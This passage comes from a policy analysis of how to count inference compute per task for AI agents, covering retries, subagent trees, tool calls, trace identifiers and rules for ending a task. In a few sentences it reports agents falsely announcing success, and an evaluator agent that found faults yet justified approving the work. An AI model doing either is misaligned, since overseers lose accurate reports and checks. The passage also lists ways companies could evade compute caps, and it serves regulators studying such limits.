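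Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a stricter rule for training that would count everything a developer spends on a project before the final system, whether or not the system needed it. They warn that leaving out discarded branches would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. However, they would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, provided the developer justifies this in an itemised report. A drafter could borrow that exemption for safety filters, but a checker that picks the best attempt shouldn't qualify, because it makes the system more capable.

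### Three possible rules for inference

These precedents suggest three ways to count attempts at a task. The narrowest counts only the attempt the user keeps. A broader rule, which follows Aguirre's distinction, counts every attempt that a machine chose among. The broadest counts everything done under one root instruction, regardless of who or what chose the result and what happened to the other attempts.

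The rules differ most for a search that resembles a lottery. Suppose each attempt uses as much computation as one attempt at the example job and has a one in 1,000 chance of success. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 attempts. The table shows the case where exactly one of the 1,000 succeeds, and it excludes the computation used for checking.

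| Rule | Three attempts, program picks (FLOP) | Three attempts, person picks (FLOP) | 1,000 attempts, program picks (FLOP) | 1,000 attempts, person picks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept attempt only | 1.09 × 10^17 | 1.09 × 10^17 | 1.09 × 10^17 | 1.09 × 10^17 |
| All attempts a machine chose among | 3.27 × 10^17 | 1.09 × 10^17 | 1.09 × 10^20 | 1.09 × 10^17 |
| Everything under the root instruction | 3.27 × 10^17 | 3.27 × 10^17 | 1.09 × 10^20 | 1.09 × 10^20 |

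A cap of 10^18 FLOP per task would allow the whole search if it counted only the kept attempt. If it counted all the compute, the search would have to stop during the tenth attempt, when the chance of having succeeded would be about 1%.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a somewhat similar search by Anthropic, in which the model looked for security flaws in the operating system OpenBSD over about a thousand runs. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, and the whole search cost less than $20,000. They point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the other runs weren't all wasted.

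The narrowest rule, which counts only the attempt the user keeps, is also hard to enforce except as a cap on each attempt, because no one knows in advance which attempt that will be. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the rule counts no compute because the user keeps none of them.

The middle rule requires an auditor to find out who made each choice, and people and machines often share the work. In August 2026, Anthropic described how a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unsolved mathematical problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After the staff member told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents and improved a known result on a related problem. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

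The staff member who asked for another try was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going", so Claude made nearly all the choices about what to pursue. A company in this position could still argue that a person had discarded the 650 ideas by asking for it. The broadest rule avoids this argument by assigning both sessions to the original root instruction, since the request to try again set no new goal.

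That rule also counts attempts that never became candidates. When an agent retries after a failed check, it may use what it learned from the failure, so the first attempt can contribute to the result even if nobody considered keeping it. Counting everything under the root instruction is the best of the three for limiting what a system can achieve with one task.

The main objection to counting retries is that it penalizes users for changing their minds. Someone who regenerates a poem 20 times would have all 20 versions counted, although they may only be looking for a style they like. But at 1,000 tokens a poem, the total is 20,000 tokens, less than a fifth of one example loop. Any cap high enough to permit useful agents would not restrict this user.

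A limit on inference should make an exception for technical faults. It could count a response only once if a fault forced the model to produce it again, much as the Commission's annex leaves out computation that a developer repeats during training to save memory. The exception should cover only responses that neither the user nor the software received. Otherwise a company could exempt any answer it rejected by calling it a fault. The provider's records should show whether it delivered the first response.

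### Running attempts side by side

Running the three attempts at the same time leaves the total at 3.27 × 10^17 FLOP but triples the rate. If each attempt takes an hour, the job finishes in one hour instead of three, and the rate rises from about 3 × 10^13 to 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

A limit on the rate would have to be very low to affect such a search. Running all 1,000 attempts in parallel for an hour would use about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 3,300 times less than the inference limit of 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's sample plan.

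Attempts that start from the same text can share the computation for that text. Brown and colleagues' formula for inference compute counts the prompt once and the output once for each sample. If the five agents in the example received the same prompts in every attempt and the provider cached them, the three attempts would use 1,535,000 fresh tokens instead of 1,635,000. The saving is larger for short answers to long prompts. For 100 answers of 200 tokens each to a 10,000-token prompt, the total falls from 1.02 million tokens to 30,000.

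Running attempts in sequence can save computation in another way, because the system can stop at the first success. In the lottery-like search, a system that stops when it succeeds, or after 1,000 attempts, makes about 632 attempts on average. Starting all 1,000 at once gives the same 63% chance of success but uses about 58% more computation, so a cap on the total favours users who can wait.

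## Counting subagents and tool calls

Each attempt at the example repair uses five agents, so a rule that counts every attempt must still specify whether it counts all five. It must also specify how to treat anything those agents start through their tools, such as a web search, a physics simulation or another company's model.

### How a lead agent hands over work

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, describes how subagents usually work. The lead agent writes a message explaining the job, and the software starts a subagent with that message, some standing instructions and usually the project's instruction files. The subagent can't see the lead's conversation or the files the lead has read. It runs its own loop and sends back only a final report.

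In the example, each subagent processes 109,000 fresh tokens and ends with a report of 1,000 tokens. An auditor who looked only at the lead's loop would see four reports arrive as tool results, which together make up less than 1% of the text the subagents handled.

Claude Code can also start a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far and reuses the lead agent's cached text. If the lead started four forks after its 25th call, each would begin with 60,000 tokens of earlier work and few new ones. Processing those 60,000 tokens without the cache would take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP per fork. If each agent had a separate cap, every fork would get a new compute allowance in addition to the work it inherited from the lead.

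Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a looser, still experimental arrangement in which each teammate is a full session. Teammates message one another and can pick jobs from a shared list. When a user turns this feature on in an interactive session, most subagents that Claude names become teammates, and Claude may name them without asking. Under a per-session cap, the same subagent could share the lead session's allowance or get its own, depending on whether Claude named it.

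People can also write to a teammate directly. The test for user messages still applies, so a message that sets a new goal starts a new task, even though the same agent does the work.

### What delegation costs

The best-known figures on token use come from Anthropic's June 2025 article *How we built our multi-agent research system*. In that system, a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel. It may start more after reading their reports, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end. Anthropic found that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as chats.

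A multi-agent system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic was comparing typical use, and people probably give larger jobs to larger systems, so the extra tokens weren't necessarily wasted.

The extra tokens seemed to help. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. When asked to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. Anthropic thinks such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

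That is a correlation on one kind of work, using models that are now old. Anthropic also reported that most coding jobs are harder to divide among agents than research, and that moving to a newer model helped more than doubling the older model's token budget. But if teams do better mainly because they use more tokens, a cap on each agent doesn't limit the main source of the gain, which is the team's total token use.

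MindStudio's *Why Claude Code Sub-Agents Cost 7x More Tokens* gives a more recent and higher figure. It cites Anthropic's documentation for the claim that agent teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the teammates plan before acting. The title applies this figure to subagents, but the figure describes agent teams, which Anthropic lists as more expensive than subagents. Anthropic also notes that token costs rise linearly with the number of teammates. A lead agent with six teammates would then use about seven times as many tokens as one agent, so the figure may mostly reflect team size.

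The overhead of delegation can be small. In the example, five agents each read a 10,000-token prompt, whereas a single agent would read only one. The extra 40,000 tokens are about 7% of the attempt's tokens. Real overheads could be larger, because subagents that can't see one another's work may investigate the same thing twice.

By default, Claude Code runs at most 20 subagents at once, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total number in a session. If each loop in the example took an hour, a lead agent could run 480 subagents in a day and use about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 100 times as much as one attempt at the repair.

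### Each agent, or the whole tree

Agents that start other agents form a tree, with the lead agent at the top. A drafter can count each agent separately, the whole tree under the root instruction, or the tree down to a set depth.

The table applies these rules to one attempt at the example job and to a larger version. In the larger version, the lead agent starts four subagents, each of those starts four more, and each of those starts another four. That makes 85 agents including the lead, each running a loop of the same size.

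| Rule | Example attempt, 5 agents (FLOP) | Larger attempt, 85 agents (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately | 2.18 × 10^16, five times | 2.18 × 10^16, 85 times |
| Lead and one layer below | 1.09 × 10^17 | 1.09 × 10^17 |
| Lead and two layers below | 1.09 × 10^17 | 4.58 × 10^17 |
| Whole tree | 1.09 × 10^17 | 1.85 × 10^18 |

Under a cap of 10^18 FLOP, only the whole-tree rule would stop the larger attempt.

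A depth limit would help an auditor, who would need complete records only for the top of the tree. But 64 of the 85 agents are in the bottom layer, so a limit that stopped one layer short would miss three quarters of the computation. A company could also put two layers of nearly idle agents at the top and have the agents below them do most of the work.

Product limits on how deeply subagents can nest change too often to serve as a legal boundary. According to the blog claudefa.st, Claude Code's subagents could not start subagents of their own until an update on 9 June 2026 allowed five levels. The default is now three, and users can change it. OpenClaw, another agent product, has a default of five, and users can choose from one to five, according to its guide *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

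The whole-tree rule can penalise routine work. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise 10,000 contracts, and the agent gives each one to a subagent that uses 20,000 tokens. On the example model, the tree uses 4 × 10^19 FLOP. If 10,000 employees each asked for one summary, each request would use only 4 × 10^15 FLOP. Under METR's definition, the summaries would be 10,000 separate tasks because none depends on another.

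A drafter could exempt branches whose results no model or program later compares or combines. This would exempt the contract summaries, but not a search of 10,000 programs for one weakness if software picked out the successful branch. But the searcher could still gain the exemption by having every subagent report directly to a person, who would pick it out instead. It would be safer to exempt only listed kinds of routine work, or to set the cap high enough for ordinary batches.

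The count also has to be in FLOP, because agents in one tree may use different models. When a user runs Claude Code on Anthropic's Fable model, the built-in subagent for searching code runs on the Opus model for many customers. If the four subagents in the example used a model with 20 billion active parameters, the attempt would still process 545,000 fresh tokens, but its computation would fall from 1.09 × 10^17 to 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP. Anthropic's agent kit reports tokens separately for each model, so a provider that knows each model's size could convert these counts to FLOP.

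### Which tool calls to count

The rule for tool calls has to depend on what the tool does. Many tool calls are trivial, but Claude Code starts its subagents through a tool, so exempting all tool calls would leave four fifths of the computation in the example uncounted.

The sizes in the table are illustrative. They assume that one core of an ordinary processor performs about 10^11 FLOP/s.

| Tool call | Illustrative size (FLOP) | Who sees the computation | AI computation? | Count it? |
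|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-second database lookup | 10^11 | Owner of the database | No | No |
| Six minutes of software tests on 16 cores | Up to 6 × 10^14 | Owner of the computer | No | No |
| One-day simulation at 10^15 FLOP/s | 8.6 × 10^19 | Owner of the cluster | No | No |
| One loop by another company's model | 2.18 × 10^16 | The other company | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the example model on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^18 | Cloud company or training service | Yes | If the same task uses the result |

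Leaving out the compute used by lookups barely changes the total. If a lookup returns 1,000 tokens, the example model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to read them, which the limit already counts and which is about 2,000 times more than the lookup itself uses. Some search tools also use a model to summarise what they find, and this should count as inference by another model.

Running ordinary code takes almost as little computation. The tests in the table take at most 3% as much as one agent loop, and most software does far less decimal arithmetic than the processor is capable of. Counting this computation would force customers to meter their own computers to make a tiny correction.

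Exempting code is risky because an agent can write a script that runs an AI model. Anthropic's list of what Claude Code can record about a tool call includes how long it took and the approximate size of the result, but not how much computation it used. The record can also show the first program in a command, but that might be the same for a script that runs a downloaded model and one that sorts a spreadsheet. The exemption should therefore exclude any code that runs a model, although an auditor may need access to the computer to check.

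The heavy simulation in the table uses about 800 times as much computation as a full attempt at the repair. If the limit included the simulation, an engineer could still start it by hand, but an agent could not start it for them. A limit meant for AI would then become an odd restriction on scientific computing.

The boundary is less clear when a trained model replaces the equations, as in some weather forecasting. A limit that covers every trained model would count that forecast but not a conventional one, even though the conventional one usually takes far more computation. A drafter worried about general-purpose agents could avoid this problem by counting only general-purpose models.

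Calls to another company's model need to count in full. Otherwise, the company in the example could run the lead agent with one provider and buy the subagents' work from another, cutting its official total from 1.09 × 10^17 to 2.18 × 10^16 FLOP. Neither provider would see the whole job, because the subagents' work reaches the first only as text returned by a tool, and the second gets requests with no sign of what they are for.

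Training jobs are the hardest to classify. The fine-tuning run in the table uses 55 times as much computation as an attempt at the repair, but less than a millionth of the EU's training threshold. If the task limit excluded such runs, a user could train a model specially for one problem and then solve it with very little inference. But agents that do AI research would almost immediately reach a limit that counted every training job, since their work is training models. METR's $10,000 test of speeding up a small model's training might well have exceeded such a limit.

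A sensible compromise is to count the training toward the task only when the agent uses the new model for that task. Waiting until the next day to use the model would not keep the training from counting, because the rule on preparation for a particular task would still apply. The same computation would also count toward the new model's training total, but this isn't double counting because the two totals have different limits and nobody adds them together.

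### When two companies report the same work

Double counting happens when one company includes another's computation in its report and the other company reports it too. Suppose the lead agent and three subagents run with provider A, and the fourth subagent runs with provider B. If A reports the whole attempt at 1.09 × 10^17 FLOP and B also reports its own loop, the regulator's total is 1.31 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 20% too high. If each provider assumes the other has reported the fourth subagent, the total is 20% too low.

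Under the simplest rule, the company that runs the model on its machines reports the computation. Provider A would report 8.72 × 10^16 FLOP and provider B 2.18 × 10^16. Any other company in the chain, such as one reselling B's model, would report only which calls it passed on.

Text passed between agents still counts in two places, because B's model uses computation to write a report and A's model uses additional computation to read it. A regulator who removed one of these amounts as a duplicate would undercount the total.

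Duplicates can also arise within one company's records. In Anthropic's agent kit, a run that resumes an earlier session reports the running total for the whole session, and Anthropic warns developers not to add these totals together. If the company ran the ten stages of its project by resuming one session, the sum would show 55 stages' worth of work instead of ten. The kit can also produce several messages from one model response, each repeating the same token counts. Anthropic tells developers to use the message IDs to count each response only once. A regulator could ask providers to do the same with the request IDs they already attach to model calls.

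### Identifiers that link the calls

Adding up a tree of calls requires knowing which calls belong to it. Software engineers have a well-tested method for this called distributed tracing, which they use when one click on a website sets off work on many computers.

The first computer creates a trace identifier, a long random number for the whole job. Each operation within the job, such as a database request, has a record called a span. The span stores its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation that started it. When one computer sends a request to another, it includes the trace identifier and its own span identifier. An engineer can later collect every span with the same trace identifier and rebuild the tree of operations from the parent links.

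Claude Code can already do this for agents. Each user prompt starts a new trace, and the agent's model calls and tool calls become spans within it. A subagent's spans sit below the tool call that started it so that, as Anthropic explains, the whole delegation chain appears as one trace. One attempt at the example job would produce 50 model-call spans for the lead agent and 200 for the subagents. Together, these spans would total 545,000 fresh tokens.

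A trace covers one user turn, but a task may take several. If the user types "continue", Claude Code starts a new trace. A legal definition would need a further identifier for the root instruction that stays the same across turns, retries and sessions. This looks technically feasible, because Claude Code can already attach a postponed tool call to the earlier turn's trace when a session resumes.

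Products also need to describe their spans in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for these records, has published *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which includes standard names for creating an agent and for asking it to do something. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.41 also separates calls to a remote agent from calls to one running inside the same software, which helps identify where a job passes to another company.

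The conventions aren't finished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*), and in late August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. A law that relied on particular field names could soon be out of date, so it would do better to require the links and leave the format to a technical standard.

Some companies have adopted the conventions anyway. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes an agent that traces its model calls, tool calls and handovers to subagents as a single tree, though users have to turn tracing on.

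In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that other people could look up information about it. This would help an investigator find out whose agent caused some damage. Knowing which agent started each subagent is just as important for adding up computation. Claude Code's records include an ID for each subagent and, if the subagent is in a deeper layer, the ID of the agent that started it.

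### Where the chain breaks

Engineers designed tracing to help companies understand their own systems. A compute limit would rely on the records tracing produces, even when the customer may want to hide something.

The customer's software normally creates the trace identifier, so it can create a new one at any time. A user could also run each of the five agents in the example from a different account, and the provider would see five unrelated loops, each using 2.18 × 10^16 FLOP. The first provider could issue a signed identifier for each root instruction and require later calls to carry it. A signature would prevent forgery, but it couldn't show that a call without an identifier should have had one.

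Treating all unlabelled calls from one account as a single task would remove the incentive to drop the identifier. But it would be unfair to a company that runs a chatbot for thousands of people through one account. Anthropic identifies such a company in its records by the credential it uses, and the company has to add its customers' identities itself.

The link can also fail when work moves between providers. Claude Code sends trace identifiers with its model requests when it connects directly to Anthropic, but not when it connects to a third-party provider. Tools for recording agent activity also have gaps. LangChain, which makes such tools, warns that its tracing for Anthropic's managed agents covers only the top-level session, not the subagents. In the example, this tracing would miss 80% of the computation.

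When a model runs locally, there may be no outside provider to keep a record. Claude Code can pass the trace identifier to any command it runs, so a local model could add its own spans to the tree, but only with software written to do so. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware and openly available models as gaps in the coverage of provider-based rules. Provider metering could enforce a limit only on calls that a provider handles.

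Ansari notes that a company that runs a model for others could also misreport which model it used. If it claimed that the example agents used a model with 20 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, the reported computation would fall by 80%, even though every token count and identifier would still be correct.

Email and task queues break the chain differently. An agent might put a job in a queue at noon, and another agent might pick it up at midnight. This is fairly easy to fix within one company, because the queue could store the root instruction's identifier with the job. An ordinary email has no field for that identifier. Even if it had one, an interactive Claude Code session ignores any trace identifier it receives from outside.

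Some work started by email arguably shouldn't count. Suppose the repair agent emails a question to a software supplier, and the supplier's own agent answers it for free under a standing order to deal with customer questions. That standing order is a root instruction of its own, so the answer reasonably belongs to a separate task. But the company could then keep work out of the count by giving a second agent in its own office a standing order to do whatever arrives by email. The definition should therefore count work that the company controls or pays for as part of the task, however the instruction is sent. This would include the second agent's work but not the supplier's free answer.

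Honest users will also have incomplete records. Claude Code's tracing is off by default. Even when on, it may lose records if the program stops suddenly, and by default it gives no warning if it can't deliver them. After some crashes, a developer can recover the lead agent's input tokens but not the subagents' usage. If missing records counted as zero, a crash in the example could remove four fifths of the total. The company running the model would still have its own logs of the calls, so those logs should be used to measure the computation, and the customer's trace should be used only to assign that computation to a task.

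## Where the count ends: agents that run for hours or resume across sessions

Over the example project's ten sessions, the agents process 16.35 million fresh tokens and use 3.27 × 10^18 FLOP. Under a law that allowed 10^18 FLOP per task, the company would never use more than a third of its allowance if each session counted as a task. If the whole project counted as one task, the agents would have to stop soon after starting the fourth session.

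### Long runs in practice

AI companies have run agents on much larger jobs than this. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. After two weeks, the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

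Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used larger teams of agents. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once on a web browser for close to a week. In another experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that the browser project involved 10 million tool calls in one week. OpenAI describes a project in which three engineers directed its coding agent, Codex, for five months.

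| Job | Length | Agents | Published volume | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compiler | Two weeks | 16 at a time | Nearly 2,000 sessions, 2.14 billion tokens | A researcher wrote and revised the tests |
| Cursor's browser | About a week | Thousands, with hundreds at a time | 10 million tool calls | None needed once the run began |
| Cursor's code migration | Over three weeks | Not given | 266,000 additions, 193,000 deletions | Careful review still to come |
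| OpenAI's software project | Five months | Not given | About 1,500 merged changes | Three engineers directed the work |

Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser run went on for a week without human intervention. His claim covers only that run. According to Lin, the team revised its instructions as the project developed, partly because an early version's design couldn't grow into a full browser.

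Carlini also let the agents choose their own work but kept changing their environment. When they tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bugs and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that let each agent work on different files. The new test redirected the whole team without a new message to any agent, so the change would not appear in a message log.

### The compiler counted three ways

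The compiler project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. The table divides the total by session and by agent, then shows how much computation the example model would need for the same number of fresh tokens. Claude's actual size isn't public.

| Unit | Number | Average tokens per unit | Average FLOP on the example model | Share of a 10^18 FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | About 2,000 | 1.07 million | 2.1 × 10^17 | About a fifth |
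| Agent | 16 | 134 million | 2.7 × 10^19 | 27 times the cap |
| Project | 1 | 2.14 billion | 4.3 × 10^20 | About 430 times the cap |

The figure per agent depends on a loose use of the word "agent". Each of the 16 was a short program that started a new Claude session whenever the last one ended. The new session began in a fresh copy of the computing environment, without the previous conversation. An auditor could reasonably count each session as a separate agent, which would give 2,000 agents and lower the average to 1.07 million tokens.

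Carlini doesn't say how many input tokens came from the cache. His figures work out to about 14 input tokens for every output token, whereas the median call in the TraceLab study had about 560, nearly all of them cached. His count of 2 billion input tokens therefore probably leaves out most of the cached text, and the table may be a fair estimate of fresh tokens.

Cursor's figures are harder to use because Lin reports "trillions of tokens" without separating cached from fresh ones. If one trillion went into the browser, that would be 100,000 tokens per tool call, which looks more like a long conversation counted again at every step than new text. At 2,000 fresh tokens per tool call, as in the example job, the browser would have taken only 20 billion. The two figures differ by a factor of 50, so a published total isn't enough to show whether a run would have broken a limit.

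### How agents carry work across breaks

Long jobs overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Anthropic compared two remedies while building complete applications with Claude. In compaction, the software summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent continues. In a context reset, a new agent starts with an empty window and reads a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps.

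Choosing between resets and compaction changes the number of sessions. Anthropic first used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached its perceived context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. With a per-session cap, switching to the newer model would have reduced the allowance for building the same application from several sessions' worth to one.

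This kind of change is likely to recur. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that software built around a model's weaknesses can become outdated as models improve. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* lists compaction among the features of a model that can work autonomously for hours.

Agents also keep files outside the conversation. Carlini told the compiler agents to update progress files often, because each new session spent a lot of time working out where things stood. Cursor's agents were meant to rewrite their scratchpad frequently instead of just adding to it. A progress file that passes from one session to the next gives an auditor good evidence that both sessions belong to the same task. But the file is normally on the customer's computer, and the provider sees only the parts the agent reads or writes.

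A customer doesn't need a special product to do this. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that an engineer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a data file. The provider would then receive a series of sessions that appear to be separate.

Crashes and long waits require a different method, which Prakash (2026) describes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*. Software can record the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning but takes the results of completed steps from the record. If those steps include model calls, the program doesn't repeat them, so an auditor who counted every step in the restarted program would count some computation twice.

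Some agents have no final step. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep until an event or a timer wakes them. Each stretch of work is a run, in which the agent receives an event, deals with it and saves information about what happened. The agent then goes back to sleep, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes such agents as lasting for days, weeks or months, with saved data that survives when the process stops and restarts.

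### Ending when the agent declares the task done

Codex's /goal feature already works this way. The user sets a goal, and its text is also the test for whether the work is complete (OpenAI, *Prompting*). Codex then continues until it judges that it has met the goal or has used up its token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the feature as a way to keep work going across hundreds of turns and restarts of the program.

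*Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) reports that the software stores one goal per conversation thread, along with the goal's status, an optional token budget and a running record of usage. This design is useful to a drafter because it counts usage by goal. The model also has a tool for marking the goal complete, which would give an auditor a clear end point.

This rule suits work that a computer can check. OpenAI advises users to give each goal one objective and one stopping condition, such as moving a program to a new framework until it passes a set of tests. Once the tests pass, the count can end without anyone present.

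On other work, agents often stop too soon. In Cursor's first attempts at the browser, Claude Opus 4.5 frequently announced success when it was far from finished, and Lin repeatedly told it to keep going. If each announcement had counted as the end of a task, each of Lin's messages would have started a new one with a new compute allowance.

The compiler run had the opposite problem, because Claude had instructions to continue until the result was perfect and the software restarted it regardless. Claude ended one of the loops, but only by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it.

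A second agent can judge whether the work is complete. In one of Anthropic's systems, the agent that built the application and the agent that evaluated it agreed on what "done" meant before each stage, and one stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment because early versions found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway. In a legal setting, the company also writes the instructions for both agents, so it could tell them to declare a task finished every hour.

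### Ending when a person accepts the result

Ending the count when a person accepts the work fits the example job well. Suppose the company checks each repair before adding it to the program and rejects the first two attempts. The count continues until the company accepts the third, so one limit covers all three attempts.

Large projects, however, involve many acceptances. In OpenAI's five-month project, the team merged about 1,500 changes, each of which would count as a separate task if a merge ended a task. That may be reasonable where the changes are independent features, but a company could also have its agents submit one difficult piece of work as a hundred small changes.

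People also approve steps partway through a task. Prakash's main example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The manager's approval lets the task continue but doesn't complete it.

If such approvals reset the count, the agents in the example could stop after every session to ask whether to proceed, and get a new allowance each time someone answered "approved". The definition would have to require that someone accept the result the root instruction asked for, and treat other approvals as pauses.

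Many users read the answer and close the window without accepting it. Leaving the count open does no harm while the agent is inactive, but when the user returns a month later with an unrelated request, something other than acceptance has to separate the two tasks.

### Ending when a person sends a new instruction

If a new instruction ends the previous task, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and later for help with a tax form has given it two tasks. The week-long browser run counts as one task under this rule, since nobody needed to instruct the agents after it started.

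The test for human input fails when a message only tells the agent to continue, so the test should be whether the message sets a new goal. Long runs are also harder to count because software sends many of the instructions. The compiler agents received the contents of the same prompt file at the start of each of their nearly 2,000 sessions. According to Willison, Codex's goal feature adds a prompt at the end of a turn to keep the model working. If a company's logs recorded such prompts as user messages, an auditor could mistake one task for thousands.

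The definition should therefore say that only a person can end a task this way, and companies would need to label automatic prompts in their records. Labels would not settle every case, because a person can write 2,000 instructions in advance and have a program send them one at a time, each with a slightly different goal. In that case, an auditor would have to check whether the later instructions depended on the earlier work.

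### Ending after a period of inactivity

Providers could apply an inactivity rule using only the times of model calls, without reading messages. The rule works reasonably well for ordinary chatbot conversations, which usually end when the user loses interest.

The parts-ordering agent is a clear counterexample, because any inactivity limit shorter than three weeks would split a single order into several tasks. This agent does so little computation that the split hardly matters, but the same rule could determine whether the example project is legal.

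Suppose the company runs one session each working day for two weeks, from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. The agents are idle for 15 hours overnight and 63 hours over the weekend.

| Inactivity that ends a task | Tasks in the project | FLOP per task | Under a cap of 10^18 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 10 | 3.27 × 10^17 | Yes |
| 24 hours | 2 | 1.64 × 10^18 | No |
| 72 hours | 1 | 3.27 × 10^18 | No |

A user can get a new allowance by waiting, but with a 12-hour idle limit, nobody could get more than two a day for the same work, so the rule acts as a crude limit on speed. It would slow down someone who wants a result by tomorrow but do little to stop someone who can wait a month. A busy standing agent might never be idle long enough for its task to end.

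### Ending at the close of a fixed window

A fixed window, such as a day or a week, prevents any count from growing forever. The compiler run would still exceed the cap if the count restarted every midnight. Its agents averaged about 153 million tokens a day over 14 days, which would take 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP a day on the example model, about 31 times the cap.

Jobs spread over several time windows can avoid the cap. With daily windows, each session of the example project counts as a separate task and stays under the cap. Weekly windows would combine five sessions and put the company over the cap, but Cursor's migration lasted more than three weeks, so it would receive at least four weekly allowances.

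A daily limit that resets at midnight also counts the same work differently depending on when it runs. Suppose the company's three attempts at a repair run from nine in the evening until three in the morning. Their computation would be split between two days, while the same attempts in the afternoon would all count toward one. A company could therefore start its largest jobs late in the evening and use almost two daily allowances in one night. A rolling 24-hour window would prevent this, but it still wouldn't capture the total computation of a job spread over several weeks.

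### Ending when the goal changes

Most of these difficulties come from events that have little to do with the work, such as a night's pause or a full context window. Under a rule based on the goal, these events don't end the count. All ten sessions of the example project fall under one count if they serve the same order, and that count ends only when someone sets a different goal.

If a change of goal ends a task, only changes made by a person should count. Otherwise, an agent could end a task by moving to the next item on its own list. When Anthropic asked for a tool for making simple video games, a planning agent expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten stages. The agents had a different immediate goal in each stage, but the person had asked for only one tool.

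People's goals also develop gradually. Cursor's browser began as a personal side project to display web pages without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, and grew into an attempt at a full browser. Most people would probably call that one project. But there is no obvious point at which a series of small revisions becomes a new goal, and companies would have a reason to count even minor revisions as new goals.

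The goal rule can also combine work that should be counted separately. Carlini had given the compiler project to several earlier Claude models, which either barely produced a working compiler or failed on large programs. The goal stayed the same, so the rule would add these attempts to the successful one, even though the later agents started from scratch. A company that retried a hard problem with each new model would eventually use up its allowance permanently. One solution is to reset the count after a long period, perhaps six months, in which nobody has worked on the goal. A user could still get a new allowance by waiting that long, but at most twice a year.

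Of the six rules, this one comes closest to measuring the computation used to produce a result. The others can still help decide when to close the count provisionally, such as when the agent declares that it has finished or the user accepts the result. The count would reopen if anyone resumed work on the same goal, so an agent that stopped too early would continue from its old total.

### Agents whose goal never ends

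The goal rule fails for a standing agent, because its goal may stay the same for years. Suppose an assistant running on the example model is told to handle someone's email. It processes 100 messages a day with 3,000 fresh tokens each, so it uses 6 × 10^16 FLOP a day and reaches the cap of 10^18 FLOP on the 17th day. After a year, it has used 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as the repair project, although no message took more than 6 × 10^14 FLOP.

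Agents that run for hours or resume across sessions are likely to become more common as they get cheaper to run. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks.

Regulators of training compute face a similar problem. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, discuss continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating a model instead of training it in separate runs. Compute then builds up gradually, with no clear start or end. This makes the EU AI Act harder to apply, because it requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

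For an ordinary training run, Erben and colleagues would have the developer give notification when it commits its machines, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. Continuous training has no single moment like this, so they suggest that the duty could arise when the developer commits to a pattern of training that it expects to exceed the threshold "within a defined time-frame". They don't say how long the time-frame should be, and ask regulators to clarify how certain the developer must be.

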